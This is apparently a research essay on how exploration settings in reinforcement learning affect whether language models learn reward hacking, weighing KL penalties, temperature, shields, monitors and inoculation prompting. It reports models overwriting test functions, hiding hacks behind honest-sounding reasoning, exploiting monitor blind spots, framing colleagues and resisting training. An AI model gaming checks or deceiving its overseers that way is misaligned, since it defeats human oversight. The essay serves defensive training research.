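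Two groups have since tried to reproduce the result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. The models learned to hack consistently, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. After learning about the hacks from documents alone, Olmo 7B framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. Its average misalignment rate over six tests was much lower, at 12.8% and 10.0%, and a version trained with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

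Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described the hacks in the prompt. They scored each run's misalignment from 0 to 1 on evaluations that included blackmail and framing a colleague. Misalignment rose as hacking began, but not in runs that never learned to hack or whose prompt called hacking acceptable. The five ordinary hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

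The main experiment tested whether an attitude instilled before reinforcement learning would survive it. The model was first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults in a developer's environment. It then described hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks more favorably. After reinforcement learning, it still scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the model trained without the documents. In a separate run, documents that linked hacking to consequentialist ethics, a link the model had not already made, did steer its later answers in that direction. The attitude a model expresses in interviews is therefore weak evidence about the motives that reinforcement will strengthen. Similarly, an agent's stated dislike of tampering is weak evidence that it will avoid tampering.

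### Changing the exploration settings

Golechha and colleagues come closest to testing exploration settings directly. When the prompt described the hacks, the models learned to use them under the ordinary settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, the researchers had to encourage exploration by sampling more answers per problem and raising GRPO's upper clipping limit, the setting that *Magistral* used to keep entropy up. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models still did not. This suggests that exploration settings can determine whether a model learns to use a hack that it knows about but rarely tries. The evidence is limited because the researchers changed both settings together and report no matched runs that isolate either one.

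Sampling more answers per problem also led to earlier hacking in a larger study, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which made 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs the model could pass by writing its own test function. The study defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the answers hack. With the same starting model, runs that sampled 32 or 64 answers per problem could reach onset sooner than runs that sampled 16.

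GRPO's arithmetic gives a reason. If one answer in a group of *k* hacks and all the others fail, rescaling gives the hack a score of √(*k* − 1). Averaging over the group divides its effect by *k*, but a group of *k* answers is also *k* times as likely as a single answer to contain a rare hack. The expected pull per problem is therefore

*p* · √(*k* − 1),

where *p* is the probability of a hack. Going from 16 answers to 64 roughly doubles the pull at each step, although the model also writes four times as many answers.

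In Deng and colleagues' environments, a hack gets the same reward as a correct solution. The example of the fork simplified this by always giving the shortcut a higher reward. A hack's reward is therefore above the group's average only when some honest attempts fail. If every other answer in the group is correct, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the hack. For a model that solves a problem 90% of the time, the other 15 answers in a group of 16 are all correct about 21% of the time. At 99%, they are all correct about 86% of the time. The danger of learning to hack is therefore lower on problems the model can already solve and greatest on those it can't.

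This may explain why the rate of hacking before training did not determine when hacking took over, and why the order of the problems mattered. Hacking took over sooner when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers then become scarce late in training and compete less with hacks. They also built a training simulator and used it to choose four orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, with slightly better accuracy before the onset. Choosing which problems a model sees, and when, can thus limit its exposure to hacks without making its sampling less varied.

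The evidence on KL penalties is less encouraging. In runs where the prompt described the hacks, Golechha and colleagues tried weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and each of the four models learned to hack under most of these weights. The earlier threshold for the weight, *D*/*G*, predicts this, since with a rescaled difference *D* of about 2, a weight of 0.02 would protect only gaps *G* above 100.

The penalty changed how the models explained themselves. At a weight of 0.02, Olmo 32B more often hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. This may be because reasoning takes hundreds of tokens and a hack only a few, so the model can stay close to the reference in most of its text while changing the action that earns the reward. Golechha and colleagues found more misalignment beyond the hacking itself without the penalty, and they suspect that models that hack without reasoning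 about it have only memorised the trick. For Olmo 7B, though, the average misalignment score was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with it. The penalty preserved honest-sounding text better than honest behaviour, so reading a model's reasoning would be a poor check on whether its avoidance had survived.

Tests of temperature during training are even rarer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning* (2026) includes runs that use the model's own token-level entropy as the reward. Training collapsed into short answers at temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. The model exploited a badly chosen reward at every temperature tried, but the runs do not show whether any disposition it already had lasted longer at one temperature than at another. Deng and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7 throughout and report no comparison between their runs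 with KL weights of 0.001 and 0.01.

### Knowing about a cheat beforehand

Value-guided avoidance in its full sense requires foresight, so it matters what a model knows before it starts to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracked this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a weak checker, counting an ability as present once its score passed 0.25. The model could judge whether its own answer was correct at about step 27, recognise what the checker would accept at about step 47, and reason about how to exploit the checker at about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. After the model found one exploit, it first described the hacked answer as correct, then became unsure, and finally acknowledged that the answer failed the task but would pass the check.

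For about 60 steps, this model could reason about the exploit but seldom used it. An agent with a strong motive against cheating could have taken that opportunity to avoid the exploit. This model went on to cheat, so knowing about the exploit was not enough to prevent cheating. The experiment does not show what a model with such a motive would have done.

The prompted runs by Golechha and colleagues come a little closer, because the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. Reinforcement still taught the models to hack. But an instruction in a prompt is a weaker reason to refrain than a motive the model already holds, and a model that follows the instruction most of the time will still sometimes hack and be rewarded for it. Telling a model about a hack can also help it discover the hack sooner. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding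 problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

In 2026, *Exploration Hacking* reported that models trained to hold back their exploration could resist being changed by reinforcement learning. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result doesn't show that they resisted because of values they had developed themselves.

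### The missing comparison

The most important missing test of the argument would start with a model shown to avoid a rewarded cheat because of its values. It would train copies of that model on the same tasks, varying one exploration setting at a time (temperature, entropy coefficient, KL weight or novelty bonus). For each copy, it would count exposures to the cheat, record when cheating took over, and compare behavior on unrelated tasks before and after training. The closest of the experiments above change several settings together, measure only hacking, or begin with a model whose reasons for not cheating nobody has established. None varies an entropy coefficient or a novelty bonus and then measures whether an earlier disposition survives.

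The main experiments don't test whether an agent's value estimates can keep it from trying a cheat. Khalifa, Deng, Golechha, Jose and their colleagues all trained with GRPO or a close relative, which has no learned value function. A test would need an algorithm such as PPO, with a value function that initially assigns the cheat a low value.

The starting avoidance is difficult to measure. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem before most of their training runs. If none of the 1,024 contains a hack, then with 95% confidence the probability of a hack is below about 0.3% and the logit gap is above 5.8. That result is consistent with a gap of 6, which gives way after a few hundred samples produce the first exposure, but also with a gap of 15. EleutherAI has been testing importance sampling to estimate such small probabilities. The method samples from a distribution in which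 hacks are common and then corrects for the difference. If the estimated rate were far too low for even one hack among all the answers in a run, engineers could conclude that the run was very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. However, a model can write the same hack in many ways, and a sampling distribution that covers only some of them will underestimate the risk.

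## Exploring for capability without losing good dispositions

An engineer who wants new skills from an agent and also wants its avoidance to last can treat exposures as something to spend. If the agent reaches the fork in *N* training samples and takes the shortcut with probability *p*, the expected number of exposures is *N* · *p*. With a logit gap *G* and a sampling temperature *T*, *p* is about e^(−*G*/*T*), so keeping the expected number below *E* requires

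*G* > *T* · ln(*N*/*E*).

To keep exposures below one in a million samples, the gap must be about 14 at a temperature of 1 and about 21 at 1.5. For a run ten times as long, it must be wider by another 2.3 and 3.5, respectively. With epsilon-greedy exploration at a two-way fork, ε would have to stay below two in a million, however wide the gap.

Actual training can far exceed this budget. In *Steering RL Training*, the small model Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems, but a flaw in the set-up let it overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, which corresponds to a gap of about 7. Each run drew 256 answers per step for 200 steps, or 51,200 in total, so even at the starting rate the model would have made about 46 attempts. Staying within a budget of one attempt would have required a gap of 10.8. Hacking took over within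 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure, and the trained models hacked on 79% of test problems.

Exposures change the policy only if they reach the update. If a filter lets a share *m* of them through, the budget becomes *N* · *p* · *m*. An engineer can reduce any of these factors, or accept the exposures and change what the update learns from them.

### When to explore

Sampling at high temperature before an agent has a good disposition can't damage that disposition, but the agent keeps what it learns, and later training may only cover it up. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes a model misbehave in contexts that have nothing to do with code. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, after which it answered the standard test questions almost without fault. When the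 prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code training, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41%. Mixing the two kinds of data hid more misalignment. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. These experiments used supervised learning, so they apply only by analogy to the question of when to explore in reinforcement learning.

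If an agent explores after it has acquired good dispositions, any of that exploration could erode them. It is probably better to explore widely in environments whose checkers are hard to exploit, such as mathematics with exact answers, and to sample cautiously where the checker may be unreliable. However, skills learned in mathematics may not carry over to long coding tasks, and the plan fails if the trusted checker has an unnoticed flaw.

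Annealing, which means starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training, also reduces exposures, but nearly all the remaining ones happen in the high-temperature phase. With a gap of 14 and a million samples, an agent that stays at a temperature of 1.5 takes the shortcut about 88 times. If only the first 100,000 samples are at 1.5 and the rest are at 0.8, it takes the shortcut about nine times in the first phase and 0.02 times afterwards. Capability should suffer little, because exploration helps language models most early in training. But the agent also has the least foresight then, so the high-temperature phase should use environments without the shortcut.

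The choice of problems matters too, and the survey by Yang and colleagues counts curriculum learning, which orders problems by difficulty, as a form of exploration. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used the same model and the same loophole, with ten runs per setting. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, it learned to hack in every unmonitored run. When they added easier problems, so that it could initially solve 49%, it hacked in 60% of runs and began about 70 steps later. Easier problems don't reduce the number of exposures, but under GRPO's rescaling each one is reinforced less. In a group of 16 answers with one hack, the hack's score is about 1.7 if three honest answers succeed and 1.0 if seven do. Extending the runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps changed little, which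 suggests that easier problems did more than delay hacking. Training on easy problems presumably teaches less in the end, although here the models trained on them solved slightly more of the same test problems.

### Supplying the solution

Noise makes an agent more likely to try rare actions, whether they are good or bad. Suppose that at another point in its task the coding agent could use an unusual but legitimate method, which also gives a reward of 2 and has the same gap of 10. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes about 110,000 visits each to adopt the method and the shortcut. Raising the temperature speeds up both equally.

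Demonstrations break this link. If someone writes out the legitimate method and the agent trains on it, each demonstration narrows the method's gap by about 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.1. After 25 demonstrations the gap is 5, and the agent finds the method by itself about once in 149 visits. The shortcut's gap does not change, except through whatever the two choices share inside the network.

Demonstrations require somebody who already knows the method, so they can't replace exploration when the aim is to discover something new. An agent also learns whatever else the demonstrations contain, as happened with the few cheats in Khalifa and colleagues' supervised data. Mentee, which defers to a human mentor, has the same strength and limit.

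### Blocking actions

A shield is a program that checks each action against a list and blocks the forbidden ones. When applied to the logits, it sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero, so the agent can sample at any temperature without taking one. This usually reduces capability only slightly, but a shield that forbids editing tests will sometimes block the agent from fixing a test that is wrong.

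Shields fail when a harmful action is missing from their list of forbidden actions. The model in *Steering RL Training* redefined the test function so that it returned before checking anything, printed values instead of comparing them, or used false test cases that fit the model's own answer. A ban on redefining the function would have stopped all of these, but it would not have stopped the model from hard-coding the expected outputs in its solution. A shield also doesn't train the agent to avoid the forbidden actions, so the agent is no more likely to avoid them once the shield is removed. If the shield replaces a forbidden action with an honest one and the training code credits the reward to the agent's original choice, the update reinforces the forbidden action.

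Constrained reinforcement learning instead puts the limit into the objective, maximising reward while holding the rate of some forbidden behaviour below a limit *d*. The common algorithm subtracts a penalty λ for each violation, raising λ while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below. At the fork, λ settles near the shortcut's extra reward of 1, where tampering no longer gives more reward. But a limit of 0.1% still permits 1,000 exposures in a million visits, and λ usually starts low, so the first exposures get nearly their full reward. Also, only detected violations count towards the limit.

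An engineer can limit a novelty bonus of *b*/√*N* to an approved region, such as the source files, so that it no longer draws the agent towards the test file. Chen and colleagues' constraint on intrinsic rewards would not do this, since it allows successful tampering. The agent may miss a useful discovery outside the region, and the region may contain a settings file that the checker reads. The shortcut itself is also still rewarded, so the agent can find it through ordinary sampling.

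An ordinary KL penalty with a weight above *D*/*G* maintains a gap but also discourages good rare ideas. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a version that compares the model with its reference only on the prompt, not the answer. This keeps the model's reading of the task close to the reference's without penalizing unusual solutions. On three tasks where standard training produced hack rates of up to 100%, this version kept them below 3%, with equal or better accuracy. The results don't establish whether it preserves an existing motive or only makes one kind of hack harder to learn.

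### Filtering what the explorer finds

A separate policy can do the risky exploration. One copy of the model samples at a high temperature, a monitor discards the samples that look like cheating, and the main policy learns from the rest. The engineer can delete the exploring copy at the end, along with any bad dispositions it learned.

At temperature *T*, a monitor that catches a share *r* of the exposures reduces them as much as widening the gap by *T* · ln(1/(1 − *r*)). At a temperature of 1, catching 95% is equivalent to widening the gap by 3.0, and catching 99.9% to widening it by 6.9. With a gap of 10, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 multiplies exposures by 28, which is more than a monitor that catches 95% can offset, since it reduces them by a factor of 20.

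The closest experiments filter the training model's own samples, so they don't test a separate explorer. In *Steering RL Training*, hacking rose to 0.9% even with a perfect filter. The model sometimes overwrote the test function while also solving the problem. Those answers passed the filter because they weren't hacks, and they taught the model to overwrite the function. Imperfect filters did worse. Two of three runs filtered by a language model judge ended in hacking. In one run with a different monitor, the filter discarded more than half of the answers, and the few hacks it missed dominated the remaining answers.

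Filtering out flagged answers has an advantage over penalising them when the monitor is a probe, which reads the model's internal activations. When Wong and colleagues penalised answers that a probe had flagged, the model's internal representations shifted until the probe stopped working. When they dropped those answers instead, the representations did not shift, though some runs still learned hacks that the probe had never recognised. Dropping answers flagged by a language-model judge brought no benefit.

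### Correcting the reward

Instead of discarding an exposure, the engineer can use it to discourage tampering. Suppose a monitor catches tampering with probability *r* and cancels its reward. The shortcut's average reward is then 2(1 − *r*), which is less than the reward of 1 for honest work when *r* is above one half. With *r* at 0.95, each exposure widens the gap by 0.18 on average, so exploration strengthens the agent's avoidance of the shortcut.

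A monitor must be more accurate to prevent hacking on hard problems. In *Steering RL Training*, a correct answer earned 3.5, a well-formatted wrong one 0.5, and a hack that the monitor caught 0.5. With a monitor that caught 90% of hacks, hacking earned 0.8 on average. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so on a problem that the model could never solve, hacks earned more than honest wrong answers and training favoured them. A larger penalty would fix this, but it would also punish honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake. Coding skill fell as monitors became less accurate, and it fell more with penalties than with filters.

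The calculation assumes that a monitor's misses are random. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that were wrong at random, and these suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Real monitors have blind spots, which the model learns to exploit during training. When a judge penalized hacking, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed neatly labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. A bigger penalty did not solve the problem. When the penalty was twice the reward for a correct answer, scaled to the monitor's suspicion, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers.

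Correcting the reward can still work where avoidance can't. Wong and colleagues also trained a medical chatbot whose reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, there was no rare action for it to avoid. Using a more capable judge with a lower threshold, together with easier questions, cut sycophancy by 23 points compared with the unmonitored model, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of accuracy.

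### Three schemes at the fork

The two gaps of 10, one against the shortcut and one against the legitimate method, can be compared directly over 100,000 visits. The learning rate is 0.1, both rare actions give 1 more reward than the usual one, and the algorithm does not correct for temperature. The monitor catches 95% of tampering, misses the rest at random and never flags honest work.

| Scheme | Visits until the agent prefers the legitimate method | Gap against the shortcut after 100,000 visits | Main weakness |
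| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection, temperature 1.5 | about 6,000 | none (closed after about 6,000) | Noise finds both actions equally |
| Temperature 1.5, flagged samples dropped | about 6,000 | 7.2 | Every missed exposure counts in full |
| Temperature 1.5, flagged samples earn 0 | about 6,000 | 14.2 | Blind spots in the monitor |
| Temperature 0.8, with 25 demonstrations | about 2,100 | 9.9 | Somebody must know the method |

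Dropping flagged samples still lets the avoidance erode, and the agent comes to prefer the shortcut after about 120,000 visits. The penalty appears to do best, but its advantage depends on its misses being random. If the missed 5% is a single trick that always passes and has its own logit, the penalty has no effect on that trick, and the agent comes to prefer it after about 120,000 visits, no later than under the filter. Demonstrations with low-temperature sampling hardly affect the avoidance, so they are the best of the three where good examples exist. Open-ended discovery requires a filter or a penalty, and the experiments above suggest doubting its advertised accuracy.

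### Letting the behaviour happen

Inoculation prompting allows the exposure. Engineers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the prompt during training and remove it afterwards. The idea is that training on a requested cheat mostly strengthens instruction-following, whereas training on an unrequested one strengthens cheating.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in supervised training, where the cheats are already in the data. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on programming answers that only passed the visible test, with prompts that, for example, requested code that works on that test and fails elsewhere. Under two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training, although every example was a hack. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally did more to keep the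 model from learning it. Small changes in wording made a large difference: "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a model against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed most of that protection. The method also needs an engineer who knows in advance what to ask for, and early tests suggested that it weakens as training goes on.

In reinforcement learning, the prompt also changes what the agent samples. An agent asked to cheat will cheat far more often, so the method exposes it to a lot of cheating right away and relies entirely on the agent learning the right lesson. Results vary widely. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training but hardly at all once the instruction was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, the protection was modest. Some runs hacked little afterwards, others had learned the hack almost completely,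 and the most protective prompt reduced coding skill the most. Anthropic's production experiments reduced wider misalignment this way, but *Vili Kohonen's Shortform* reports that the models still hacked almost half the time under a prompt that told them not to.

The prompt can also become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong trivia answers under an inoculation prompt and then asked it unrelated questions. Under the original prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. When it had trained on its own answers, similar and opposite prompts had no such effect. This is mildly encouraging for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers.

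O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to mark more clearly where the permission applies. Before the later stages of training, they gave a 120-billion-parameter model synthetic documents about a special mode, marked by an invented word, in which an AI may misbehave. They then rewarded the model for dangerous advice when the prompt put it in that mode. With the broadest set of documents, every run stayed well behaved outside the mode, while at least one run with ordinary inoculation prompting did not. But ordinary prompting did better when the reward also covered following instructions. In a supervised version, telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without the invented word, raised its rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The method did not work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model.

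Kohonen argues that inoculation is the wrong tool for reward hacking because it confines a behaviour to contexts that resemble training, and most of a coding agent's deployment resembles training. He would instead steer exploration away from the hack. An engineer can combine the two ideas by sampling answers under a prompt that discourages cheating and computing the update as though the prompt had allowed it. If the discouragement adds 2 to the gap, exposures become about seven times rarer, and the model learns the milder lesson from those that remain.

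Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes choosing in advance which motive reward hacking will reinforce. Training would first give the model a limited motivation to score well on its current task, which users could later satisfy by promising full marks whatever the model does. The proposal came without experimental results. It also conflicts with value-guided avoidance because, as Redwood Research acknowledges, a model that regards score-seeking as acceptable may resist hacking less and start hacking sooner. The proposal makes most sense as a fallback for engineers who expect such avoidance to fail.

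### When less exploration is the greater risk

A tight exposure budget preserves bad dispositions as well as good ones. Suppose the coding agent learned early to tamper, so the gap of 10 now favors tampering over honest work. The designers repair the checker, so that tampering earns 0 and honest work earns 1. At a temperature of 0.8, the agent tries honest work about once in 270,000 visits. At 1.5, it does so about once in 790. Until it does, every answer in a GRPO group earns 0, so the model learns nothing from the repaired reward. Here the engineer should raise the temperature or, better, supply demonstrations of honest work.

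How much to explore depends on whether the engineer trusts the agent or the reward checker more. Low exploration is better when the agent already behaves well but the checker may be unreliable. Wide exploration is better when the checker is reliable but the agent may not behave well. When both are in doubt, which is probably common, neither setting is safe, and the engineer's time is better spent improving the checker.

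A low exploration budget can also hide a model's deliberate resistance to training. *Exploration Hacking* distinguishes two kinds of resistance. In the first, the model avoids high-reward behaviour, so its reward curve stays flat. In the second, it lets its reward rise while steering training towards a worse policy of its choosing. A flat curve is not unusual at low sampling temperatures, so an engineer who wants to catch the first kind has to test the model occasionally with a higher temperature or outside demonstrations.

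### What to watch during a run

The most useful number is the count of exposures, including failed attempts, because average reward and average entropy can look normal while exposures rise. If the budget allows one exposure, the count would reach four by chance only about 2% of the time, so at four the engineer should stop and return to a checkpoint from before the first exposure. Continuing with stricter settings is not enough, because the gap does not recover by itself. To detect a narrowing gap before any exposure happens, the engineer can feed the model a written example of a known cheat every few steps and record the log-probability it assigns, though this works only for cheats that somebody has thought of.

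Monitors also need checking. The judge that Wong and colleagues used in training lost 43% of its accuracy over three runs, and three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34% on the same answers. A second automatic judge is therefore a weak check, and it is better to have people or exact tests grade a small random sample. Other warning signs are a rising share of flagged answers and an average reward for known hacks that rises above the average for all other answers.

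Tests of behaviour should include cues from the training environment, since standard questions missed most of the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found. Engineers also need several runs with different random seeds, because models trained with identical settings often cheated habitually in one run but not in another. Where that is too expensive, Deng and colleagues' simulator can forecast when hacking will begin under a given training recipe, and its forecasts were more accurate than those from five real runs.
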